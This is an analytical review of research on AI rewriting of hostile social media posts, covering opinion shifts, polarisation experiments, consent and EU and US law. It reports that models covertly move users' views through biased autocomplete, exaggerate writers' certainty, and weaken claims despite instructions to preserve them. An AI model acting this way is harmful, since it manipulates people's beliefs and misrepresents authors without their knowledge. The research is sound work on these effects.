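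Selection roughly halved the added extremity, but it also reduced the gains in perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Readers tended to see the same writers as extreme, confident and clear, so selecting against one impression weakened the others. Fewer writers preferred the selected paragraphs to their own, and Röttger and colleagues think the smaller gains are the reason. Generating several candidates at once may also have contributed, since the model might write each one slightly worse.

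A company that measures success by how often users accept its suggestions would therefore have a reason not to use this remedy. Training a softener on authors' acceptances would create the same problem, because these writers accepted the more distorted text more often.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

In two further experiments, Röttger and colleagues tested whether such changes affect how readers treat the writer. They again used pairs made up of a writer's own paragraph and an AI version, selecting the 200 pairs in which the AI version had changed readers' impressions the most and the 200 in which it had changed them the least.

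In a test of trust, 802 readers received 20 pence for each of four paragraphs. They could keep the money or send some of it to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive three times the amount sent and decide how much to return. In a test of persuasion, 7,996 other readers gave their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra money sent to AI-assisted writers | Extra shift towards the writer's view, in points out of 100 |
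|---|---|---|
| All | 1.56p | 1.41 |
| AI changed impressions least | 0.58p | No significant difference |
| AI changed impressions most | 2.49p | 2.87 |

The researchers take this to mean that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself. But they did not assign the level of distortion at random. In the main study, AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the most distorted pairs probably contained the worst human writing. Their measure of distortion also counts gains in clarity and information. Readers may simply have trusted and believed better paragraphs.

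Either way, people who use such a tool gain influence relative to those who don't, and authors have no obvious reason to refuse it. The advantage may not extend to a tool that softens posts, which could make a post more persuasive by removing an insult or less persuasive by weakening its claims.

### When the author's opinion moves

In the main study, writers put their opinions into words before they saw any AI text. Autocomplete suggests words while a person is still writing, and can change the opinion itself. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total.

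*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterwards than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

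Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This result is harder to dismiss because people who reject every suggestion might be expected to disagree with the AI more than average. A platform that looked only at accepted edits would miss this kind of effect.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that favoured one side. When one person began with "In my view", it suggested a claim that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, but not among people who wrote alone.

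Science News reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias before or immediately after they wrote did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," researcher Mor Naaman said, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Bhat and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the AI had suggested it, even when the analysis excluded text they had copied. Their interviews suggest this happened because the suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out the next thought. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

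These results show a limit of asking writers to approve suggestions. Writers judge a suggestion by their current views, so if it has changed those views, they can sincerely approve a post they would have rejected earlier.

The effect is probably weaker for a softener. The researchers deliberately made their models argue for one side, and they measured attitudes only shortly after writing. A softener starts from a finished post, so the author has already chosen the arguments. Naaman guards against the effect in a similar way, by writing down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, Science News reports. But a softened version could still influence its author afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their attitudes from what they have written. Someone who agrees to post "it is not clear that they help anyone learn" might become less sure about uniforms.

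### The same content in fewer styles

Rewriting can also make different authors sound alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (the authors' version of a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts asked for ordinary edits, such as improving the grammar or rephrasing the text. The researchers scored each text's complexity from its word variety and sentence structure, then measured how much the scores varied from text to text.

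They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%, but their detailed results are less uniform. Of 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, nine fall in that range, two show a smaller drop, and one shows an increase that was not significant. The general pattern is still clear, and the variance of published Reddit stories, local news and abstracts also declined after ChatGPT appeared.

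Sourati and colleagues also conclude that the rewrites kept the core content. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that AI changes what readers think an author believes, because the two studies measured different things. Sourati's team compared embeddings and found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four members of the team also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts and found only minor differences. A rewritten story can pass both checks by keeping its characters and events. But if a rewrite made an opinion more certain while keeping its topic and reasons, embeddings would probably not show the change, since they can miss even a reversal of meaning.

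A rewrite can keep a comment's argument but no longer show that its author has lived through the problem. For example, a model might change the invented comment "Uniforms are a rip-off. My mum skipped dinners to buy mine." to "School uniforms can place a significant financial burden on low-income families." Abdulhai and colleagues found that models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns from student essays even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, a sign that the writing became less personal.

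Röttger and colleagues also found that readers' ratings of the writers varied less for AI paragraphs than for human ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. Writers who had seemed unusually unconfident gained about 18 points for confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. AI therefore raised the average confidence rating mostly by making hesitant people sound sure. In a political argument, this hides which opponents have doubts and might be open to persuasion.

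Rewriting may also obscure an author's political side. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches. After a model had rewritten the speeches, the classifiers were less accurate and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The classifiers had learned from unedited speeches, so they may have misread the style of AI text. But the direction of these errors matches the liberal lean that Tsirtsis and colleagues found on most topics in their audit.

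### Authors of hostile posts

*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), the smallest of these studies and the closest to softening, describes a browser extension that suggests three replies to hateful posts. Four of the ten participants were more willing to post their reply than when they wrote alone, two were less willing and four did not change. Several said their own replies were sharper than the suggestions, and their comments suggest a conflict between replying calmly and expressing what they felt. They also said that adding ideas, choosing among the suggestions and revising the result helped them feel responsible for the reply.

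Ten people are too few to show whether authors would accept softer words, but that conflict is likely to be stronger for people who write hostile posts. In the large experiments, people wrote about assigned subjects for researchers, and the AI reduced anger only slightly. A softener would remove much more anger, and the authors would often be in the middle of an argument. They may notice the change and refuse it, or accept it to get the post published, especially if the alternative is removal.

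It is also unclear whether softened posts would make their writers seem more extreme or more moderate than they are. Röttger's models exaggerated opinions, while the 2024 rewriter trained only for appropriateness often replaced opinions with statements of respect for all views. Repeating Röttger's main study with hostile posts could settle this. Writers would record their position and how certain they were of it before seeing the softened version. Some readers would then judge the original post and others the softened one, and the researchers could check which group's judgments were closer to what the writer had reported.

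## Whether softer wording reduces hostility between political opponents

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts rewritten posts into people's own social media feeds and then measures how they feel about political opponents. The idea that softer posts reduce hostility therefore rests on indirect evidence. In the experiments closest to rewriting, new wording briefly made people more open to opponents, but besides removing insults, it also acknowledged the other side or weakened the writer's claim.

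### Softened headlines

The tools for a direct test already exist. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that shows altered content inside Reddit's older interface and stops participants' votes and comments from reaching the real site. In a trial with 219 people, the altered posts did not seem significantly less realistic than real ones. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a browser extension that also lets researchers alter posts for experiments. Neither project has tested how softer wording affects readers' feelings.

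The closest experiments on readers used news headlines. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed 176 Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American channel. Each headline appeared at random either as published or with milder words chosen by OpenAI's o3-mini. In one, Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism", and a "license to discriminate" became a "permission to discriminate". The milder words made no detectable difference to how biased readers thought the headlines were or how much they trusted them. Trust rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

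In another experiment, Feroz and Kunst let the model restructure whole sentences and asked for "a conservative communication style". This time conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the change. But the model also weakened the claim in the headline about Trump, although the prompt had told it to preserve facts and core viewpoints. The original headline stated that the policy was a licence to discriminate, while the new one stated only that people "viewed" it as permitting discrimination. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving opponents a weaker claim to disagree with. The experiment also measured trust in headlines, not liking for the people who agree with them.

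Feroz and Kunst also had six language models answer as if they were the Republicans in the first experiment. All six responded clearly to the milder words, although the real Republicans had not. A developer who tested a tool for softening posts only on simulated readers could easily conclude that it worked when it had no effect on real people.

### Rephrasing in arguments about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, came closer to the question, because they measured how people felt about their opponents. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws, and each pair chatted online. In a random selection of pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT and far weaker than current ones. The program intercepted that person's first message of more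 than four words, and another one every other turn. It offered three alternatives:

- a restatement of the partner's point, to show that the author had understood it
- a message that accepted the partner's right to a different view, without agreeing
- a politer version of the author's message

The message's writer could send one of the suggestions, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time (1,798 of 2,742). Elsewhere, the paper reports 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798. The 1,798 and 2,742 may both count each message twice, which would leave the share unchanged.

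The suggestions mostly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", here meaning willingness to respect and understand people on the other side of the gun debate in general. Among partners in full-length chats, with four or more suggestions, reciprocity was about 6 points higher. The people who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation significantly higher, but their reciprocity was close to their partners'.

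Opinions on gun laws changed no more than they did in chats without suggestions. A softener should ideally work this way, reducing affective polarisation without pushing anyone towards a different policy. But when Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for softening hostile posts than it might seem. GPT-3 offered suggestions whether or not a message was rude, so many of the originals were probably harmless. Its suggestions also often added new content. In an illustration in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the suggested restatement of "You are incredibly naive" begins "I understand that you value", which replaces the insult instead of softening it. The partner may have felt understood because of a thought GPT-3 added.

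The researchers confirmed that the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals. But a message can still be about background checks while taking a vaguer position on them. The researchers also found more hedges in the rephrased messages, so some of the goodwill may again have come from weaker claims.

### Choosing whom to talk to

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with a current model. In the nearest follow-up, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied whether suggestions from GPT-4o affect whom people choose to talk to. Participants held four three-minute discussions of a controversial topic in groups of three or four, and could move to another group after each one.

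The researchers ran 20 sessions without AI and 20 with each of two kinds of AI suggestion. Individual suggestions defended the participant's own position firmly, "even if it is divisive". Relational suggestions also took account of the other members' positions, acknowledging their points and looking for common ground. The main outcome was segregation, the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. It would be 1 if everyone talked only to people with the same opinion. The table compares both kinds of suggestion with sessions without AI.

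| Outcome | Individual suggestions | Relational suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages written by AI | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| Positive tone | +0.048 | +0.136 |
| Segregation, extra change per round | −0.010 (not significant) | −0.056 |
| Distance between groups' opinions, extra change per round | +0.184 | −0.060 (not significant) |

Relational suggestions made the groups more mixed. Few participants changed their opinions, so this happened mainly because people with different views ended up in the same groups. Messages that participants wrote themselves also became more positive.

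The individual suggestions are more relevant to softening. They also made the tone somewhat more positive, but the groups' opinions moved further apart than without AI. A pleasant tone was therefore not enough to keep opponents talking to each other. A tool that softens a post without changing its meaning would fall somewhere between these two kinds of suggestion, since it should remove contempt without making the post firmer or adding common ground.

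Huq and colleagues did not measure how much people disliked their opponents. GPT-4o also drafted new messages from survey answers instead of rewriting what people had typed, and participants made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they used. In a separate 2026 experiment, the researchers only told people to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground. This had no detectable effect on segregation, which suggests that people need help with wording as well as advice.

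A model can also write a single statement for a whole group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses experiments in which one such system, the Habermas Machine, left groups less divided on the issue than before. This is a reduction in ideological polarisation. Participants knew they were working towards a shared text, whereas the author of a post usually wants to express a personal opinion.

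### Asking authors to soften their own words

Platforms have tested pre-posting warnings, which leave any rewording to the author, on far more people. Twitter ran the better-documented test, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Two of the three worked at Twitter. For six weeks in early 2021, an algorithm looked for offensive replies that users were about to send. Half of the 219,052 users in the experiment then saw a prompt that let them edit, delete or send the reply.

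Users revised 22% of the prompted replies, cancelled 9% and sent 69% unchanged. They sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who never saw a prompt, while their total number of replies did not change significantly. Their prompted tweets also received fewer offensive replies. But the prompts became less effective with repetition, as users increasingly sent their replies unchanged.

OpenWeb, whose software handles comments on news sites, ran a similar test with Google's Perspective tool. The test covered 400,000 comments by about 50,000 users, according to the news report *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?*. After seeing a prompt, 34% of users edited their comment and 36% posted it anyway. About a quarter tried to trick the filter, for example by misspelling words or putting spaces between letters. It is unclear from the report whether that quarter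 refers to all prompted users or only to those who made changes.

Such tricks would also make a platform's results look better than they are. Twitter used the same algorithm to trigger prompts and to count offensive replies, so an insult that the algorithm no longer recognised would count as an improvement. Neither test measured what political opponents thought of each other.

Participants in Argyle and colleagues' study accepted two thirds of GPT-3's suggestions, while Twitter users revised 22% of the replies they were prompted to reconsider. This may be partly because accepting a ready-made alternative takes less effort than rewriting. But Argyle and colleagues recruited people for a study, while Twitter interrupted people who were about to insult someone. On a real platform, the acceptance rate for a tool that suggests softer wording could be much closer to 22%.

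### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The best evidence on people's feelings towards opponents comes from experiments that changed the order of posts in real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two parallel experiments with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension left participants' feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for seven. In one experiment, it moved certain political posts far down the feed, and in the other, it inserted extra posts of the same kind at random positions.

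On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect equals at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the US. Seeing fewer of the posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. An earlier study with fixed feeds, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), also found less partisan animosity when such posts were moved down or replaced.

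*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a six-month field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The results include only people who completed at least one survey and kept the study's browser extension for at least a week. Across all five altered rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The table shows the results most relevant to civility, along with the results of adding news for comparison.

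| Change to the feed | Fall in affective polarisation (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All five rankings combined | 0.027 | Yes |
| Civil posts moved up | about 0.02 | No |
| Civil posts moved up, toxic posts moved down | 0.042 | Yes |
| News from varied sources added | 0.044 | Yes |

The figure for moving civil posts up comes from Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, which suggests that more civility may not be enough unless hostile posts also become less visible. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the difference between the two civility rankings was not itself significant. Adding news worked about as well as moving toxic posts down, so hostile wording is not the only thing in a feed that affects how people see their opponents.

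These experiments don't test rewording, because moving a post down the feed hides its opinion as well as its tone. If the invented post about school uniforms moves down, a supporter of uniforms sees neither the insult nor the argument about poor families, and reads some other post instead. A softened version would still show that reader an opponent's argument. Softening might reduce hostility more than hiding the post does, if it makes opponents seem more reasonable than the reader expected. It might reduce hostility less, if the opinion was more annoying than the insult.

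Piccardi and colleagues also selected the posts they moved for more than rude wording. They used a language model to check for eight features, including support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post if it had at least four. A calm argument for ignoring an election result could have several of these features, and softer wording would not remove them. To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would have to show some readers the original post and others a faithful rewrite in the same position.

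### Reddit after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release gave researchers a chance to look for changes in ordinary political arguments, where nobody assigned people to use AI. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed about 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with the same months a year earlier:

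effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

Subtracting the earlier year's change, a method called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove changes that happen every winter. For example, if toxicity fell by 0.003 around the release and by 0.001 a year earlier, the estimated effect would be −0.002. The researchers also compared each commenter's earlier and later comments, so that a change in who was commenting would not distort the result.

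Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 1% of the average comment's score of 0.173. Wang and colleagues point out that this fall would move a typical comment to the least toxic fifth, but that is probably because many comments have almost identical scores. A separate hostility score fell by about 0.004, from an average of 0.504. This score is crude because it measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", so a calm discussion of racism might score highly.

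Political language, however, became more partisan. The researchers scored each comment by how closely its phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative, by about 0.003 each on a scale from −1 to 1. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI-assisted text seems calmer but more extreme, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models often push posts further to one side.

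It is much less certain that ChatGPT caused the fall in hostility. The months before its release included the end of the campaign for the US midterm elections on 8 November 2022, while the comparison year had no such election, so hostility may have fallen because the campaign was over. The researchers repeated their analysis with false release dates, including one close to the midterms, and found no similar polarisation, but they describe those tests only for political slant, not for toxicity. Tests with earlier dates also can't rule out the effects of events after the release, such as a congressional committee's criminal referral of Trump in December.

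Differences between users raise further doubts about whether AI reduced hostility. Political language shifted mainly among less active users, whose writing began to look more like AI text, but hostility fell most clearly among the most active users, whose writing showed little sign of AI. Wang and colleagues found less hostility even in comments they classified as human-written, and suggest that the most active users adapted to a politer environment. That is possible, but a general calming after the election would produce the same pattern.

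Identifying AI text was also difficult. The researchers used a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019, and treated the 30% of comments it rated least likely to be human as AI-assisted. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed. It evidently mistakes a lot of ordinary Reddit writing for AI text. The study shows that political comments can become slightly politer and more partisan at the same time, but it is weak evidence that AI made them politer. It also measured only what people wrote, not how they felt about each other.

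### Less provocation or hidden hostility

Softer posts could reduce hostility by keeping arguments from escalating. *Thread With Caution* (2022) surveyed users of r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, about what usually happens after an uncivil comment that moderators don't remove immediately. Of those who answered, 22 said more uncivil replies follow, and 5 said the discussion becomes civil again. Twitter's experiment is consistent with the survey, since users who saw prompts received fewer offensive replies.

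Rudeness also makes people less willing to listen. *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) reports an experiment in Japan with civil and uncivil comments about Fumio Kishida, then prime minister. After an uncivil comment, participants were less willing to see other comments by the same person, by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. This held for Kishida's supporters, opponents and neutral participants.

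But that reluctance can also protect readers. They can take an insult as a warning that the author may not be worth arguing with, and softening the post removes the warning without removing the contempt. A supporter of school uniforms might reply in good faith to the softened post and receive abuse. If software softened every later message too, the reader might like the author more, but only because the software had hidden what the author thought. The OpenWeb users who disguised their insults show that people can change their wording without changing their attitude.

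How much hostility stays hidden probably depends on whether authors take part in the softening. People who received GPT-3's suggestions became more willing to respect their opponents, and Twitter users who saw prompts later wrote fewer offensive tweets. When software changes a post only on the reader's screen, the author has no reason to become less hostile. Researchers could test for hidden hostility by showing readers a softened post and then the same author's next post, unedited. If these readers ended up disliking the author more than readers who had seen the original insult, the softening would have increased hostility.

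## Consent, disclosure and responsibility for the changed words

Whose words a softened post contains also depends on whether the author took part in changing it. An author who accepts a rewrite, even carelessly, has chosen to publish it. If a platform changes the words on its own, the post still appears under the author's name, and the author may have to answer for a sentence that software wrote. The table compares five arrangements.

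| Arrangement | Who consents | Who seems to be speaking | Who can check the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits offered to the author | The author, to each edit | The author | The author, before posting |
| Full rewrite offered to the author | The author, to the whole text at once | The author | The author, with more effort |
| Automatic rewrite with a label and the original available | Nobody, except through the terms of service | The author, with the platform as a visible editor | Author and readers, after posting |
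| Automatic rewrite without notice | Nobody | The author, wrongly | Almost nobody |
| Rewrite at the reader's request | The reader | The tool, reporting what the author wrote | The reader, by opening the original |

Authors consent most clearly when they approve each edit, but only if they read the edits. Röttger and colleagues found that writers changed few of the AI paragraphs they were given. Consent also means less when refusal is penalised. If a platform offers a choice between a softer version and removal, accepting the softer version shows only that the author prefers it to having the post removed.

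A label with a link to the original lets anyone compare the two versions, but it also leaves the insult one click away. The rewrite therefore protects only the readers who don't click, and those readers can't notice if it changed a claim.

### Keeping a speaker in the discussion

The case for rewriting is clearest when a platform would otherwise delete the post. A faithful rewrite of the invented post about school uniforms removes the insult "only an idiot" but keeps the argument about poor families, which deletion would also remove. The author still has a say, and supporters of uniforms can read an objection without being called idiots. Rewriting also helps moderators. L3S describes the present system of flagging, reviewing and removing posts as slow, expensive and stressful for the people who do it.

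Rewriting might help most with borderline posts. The Hannover group noted in 2024 that platforms, when in doubt, may delete posts that are not clearly inappropriate, partly to protect themselves from legal liability. Rewriting is a milder option that could keep some of those posts online.

But this argument applies only to posts that a platform would otherwise remove. More than half of the arguments in the corpus behind the group's taxonomy were at least partly inappropriate, and few platforms would delete so many. If a post would have stayed up, rewriting it is an extra intervention rather than an alternative to removal. Because rewriting seems mild and costs little, a platform could easily use it far more often than removal.

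How much work moderators save depends on who checks the rewrites, and a platform saves the most work when nobody does. If authors check them, moderators may never see the post. If moderators check them, they have to read the abuse and compare it with the new version, which takes longer than deleting the post.

### Words the author did not choose

A platform that deletes a post silences the author without misquoting them, and the author can say elsewhere that the platform took it down. An author whose post was rewritten first has to convince people that they never wrote the words under their name. If the new version drops their position, people on their own side may blame them for it.

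Supporters of rewriting can reply that a platform should ask before changing a post, or at least show the original. Either step would address much of the objection, but it would also rule out automatic rewriting without notice.

Another objection is that anger can be justified. Suppose a parent writes to a school, "You made my daughter stand in the corridor because I couldn't afford the blazer. Shame on every one of you." A language model might soften this to "I was disappointed by how the school handled my daughter's missing blazer." The new version reports only a feeling and drops the accusation that particular people humiliated a child and should be ashamed of it.

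Critics call such rewriting tone policing: objecting to how people speak instead of responding to what they say. It most affects people who have reason to be angry. Ziegenbein and colleagues (2026) warn that tools like theirs could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking, and could most harm marginalised groups whose style differs from the norms in the training data.

Their taxonomy shows how such norms enter the system. One of the flaws it lists is emotion too strong for the issue, so annotators have to decide how much an issue ought to matter to the person posting. A parent who skipped meals to buy a blazer may reasonably disagree with their judgement. Classifiers that penalise a dialect add another norm, which nobody chose deliberately.

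A defender can reply that every moderated platform imposes norms of speech, and that deleting posts is a harsher way to do so. If a classifier wrongly flags a post in African American English, a suggested rewrite that the author can ignore does less harm than removing the post. Insults also drive people out of discussions, including some members of the groups that tone policing harms.

This reply is convincing for suggestions but much less so for automatic rewriting. People notice when a biased classifier deletes their posts, and they can complain. But if it rewrites the posts instead, a group's way of speaking could slowly disappear from a platform while its members seem to post as much as before.

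### From the reader's view to the author's approval

The Hannover group's position has become stricter. In 2024 the researchers gave priority to readers, because inappropriate content may harm them. In 2026 Ziegenbein and colleagues wrote that an author should be able to accept, reject or modify each suggestion, and that nobody should use the system to rewrite content without human review. They also want users to know that the suggestions reflect one particular idea of what is appropriate.

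The group's position changed less between 2024 and 2026 than it seems, because the earlier one was mainly about who should judge the quality of a rewrite and the later one is about who should approve it. In 2024 the group already had ethical doubts about changing a text without the writer's agreement, and said this raises the question of whether the platform or the author is responsible.

The group has not yet tested its recommendation in experiments. Hired readers again judged the 2026 system, so nobody knows how often authors would accept its edits or regret accepting them. The system also does not enforce human review.

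### When the reader asks for a softer version

A reader can also ask for a politer account of a hostile discussion. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes The Politer, a tool built with Anthropic's Claude in about an hour. The user gives it a thread from X, Bluesky or Threads. The tool discards the insults, looks for the underlying arguments and builds the best version of each. It then writes a neutral report on the main debate and includes any interesting tangents.

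Chua tried the tool on a Threads discussion about transgender players in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league. It reduced about 500 comments to about 500 words. According to its summary, one side argued that the league can distinguish a sincere transgender identity from a performance, while the other argued that a league which accepts people's stated gender cannot then judge their sincerity. Chua did not think these were great arguments, but found it useful to learn what they were without reading the abuse.

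This arrangement avoids most of the problems with consent. The thread stays unchanged, the tool does not publish new words under anyone's name, and the reader knows that software wrote the report. People have long summarised angry arguments for each other in calmer language.

The report can still mislead the reader who asked for it. It gives the best version of each argument, which may be better than anything people said in the thread. A reader could conclude that opponents are more thoughtful than they are, or that the two sides are equal in number because each gets a paragraph. The report also hides how many commenters made no argument. Chua tested the tool on one thread, with almost no debugging, and says it is not a real product.

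Restyling individual posts on the reader's screen is riskier than writing a report, because each new sentence appears where the author's words were. If the reader replies to a phrase that the author never wrote, both will be confused. If the reader shares a screenshot, other people will take the softened version for a quotation. A tool could reduce these risks by keeping a visible mark on every changed post, including in screenshots, or by writing "this person argues that" instead of imitating the author's voice.

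### Which rewrites need a label in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two rules that matter for rewriting:

- **Marking:** a company that provides a system for generating or altering text must add marks to the output that software can detect.
- **Disclosure:** a "deployer", meaning someone who uses AI other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must tell readers if AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

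Both rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The marking rule has an exception for AI that assists with standard editing, and another for AI that does not substantially alter the text or its meaning. The guidelines exempt grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing, but not changes that materially affect "meaning, style or intent". A softener is meant to change style, so even a faithful one may have to mark its output. But in its list of examples, the European Commission requires marks for rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning", which could be read as requiring all three. Applied to the post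 about uniforms, the guidelines seem to give these results:

| Change | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake | No |
| "Only an idiot would want" becomes "There is no good reason to want" | Unclear, because the tone changes but the position does not |
| "nobody has shown" becomes "it is not clear that" | Probably, because the claim changes |
| The post now endorses both sides | Yes |

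The exception depends on what each rewrite changes, so the same softener may have to mark some rewrites and not others. To do this reliably, it would need to detect when it had changed a claim, which it can't do with current similarity scores. The guidelines also exclude very short outputs such as single words, so an edit suggestion that replaces "cost" with "save" might not be covered by the rule, even though it reverses the author's point.

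Readers also learn little from marks. They have to run a detection tool to find a mark, and the mark shows only that AI generated or altered the text. The European Commission says that providers don't have to keep a full history of a text's modifications, so a company could follow the marking rule and still leave readers unable to recover the author's original words.

The disclosure rule requires a visible notice. It might cover many political posts, because under the guidelines opinions count as information and politics counts as a matter of public interest. But private individuals are not deployers, so an ordinary user who accepts a softer version doesn't have to disclose it. A company that publishes rewritten posts on matters of public interest would have to disclose the rewriting, unless a competent person had examined the substance and someone took editorial responsibility. Glancing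 at the rewrite and clicking "accept" would not be enough to qualify for this exception.

A platform that rewrites users' posts on its own initiative looks like a deployer, because it decides what the AI is for and how to use it. The guidelines exempt platforms that only pass on other people's content, but an automatic rewriter also changes it. Rewriting political posts without telling readers would therefore probably break the disclosure rule, though a platform might argue that informing the public was the author's purpose, not its own. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

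The guidelines are less strict about rewriting for one reader. For example, they do not require a visible notice on a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Summaries still generally need machine-readable marks, so a commercial version of Chua's tool would probably have to add them.

### Whether a rewrite counts as moderation

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must explain the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The article covers any restriction on the visibility of a specific item, including removal, disabling access and demotion, but it doesn't mention changing a post's words.

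An automatic rewrite that replaces the original probably still counts as removal. Readers can no longer see what the author wrote, so the platform has in effect taken down one text and published another. A platform could object that the post is still visible, but accepting this argument would let it avoid the duty by keeping a few of the author's words. The case is less clear if the original stays available behind a label, which resembles demotion because the author's words are still there but harder to find.

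A suggestion needs no statement if the author is free to refuse it, because it restricts nothing. If the platform removes the post because the author refused, the removal does need a statement.

The duty also depends on why the platform intervened. If a post is legal and follows the rules, but the platform softens it to make the site more pleasant, Article 17 does not seem to apply. Authors who had broken no rule could then receive less explanation than those who had. Article 14 offers some protection by requiring platforms to describe their restrictions in their terms and apply them with due regard to freedom of expression. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

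A platform that rewrites posts could also become liable for them. The Act protects hosting companies from liability for illegal material that users provide, as long as the companies don't know about it or act quickly once they do. According to the Act's preamble, this protection does not cover information that the company itself provides. A false accusation introduced by the rewriter would arguably count as information from the platform, even if it appeared under a user's name.

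### Could a US platform become a co-author?

The equivalent US protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which nobody may treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it, so a platform and a user can share responsibility for the same post.

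Courts have allowed some editing. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that making minor changes to an email before publishing it did not make the editor a co-developer of its content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same court asked whether a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. A site could correct spelling, remove obscenities or shorten a message and keep its protection, the court said, if the edits were unrelated to the illegality. But a site would lose protection if it deleted "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork, because the edit would create the libel.

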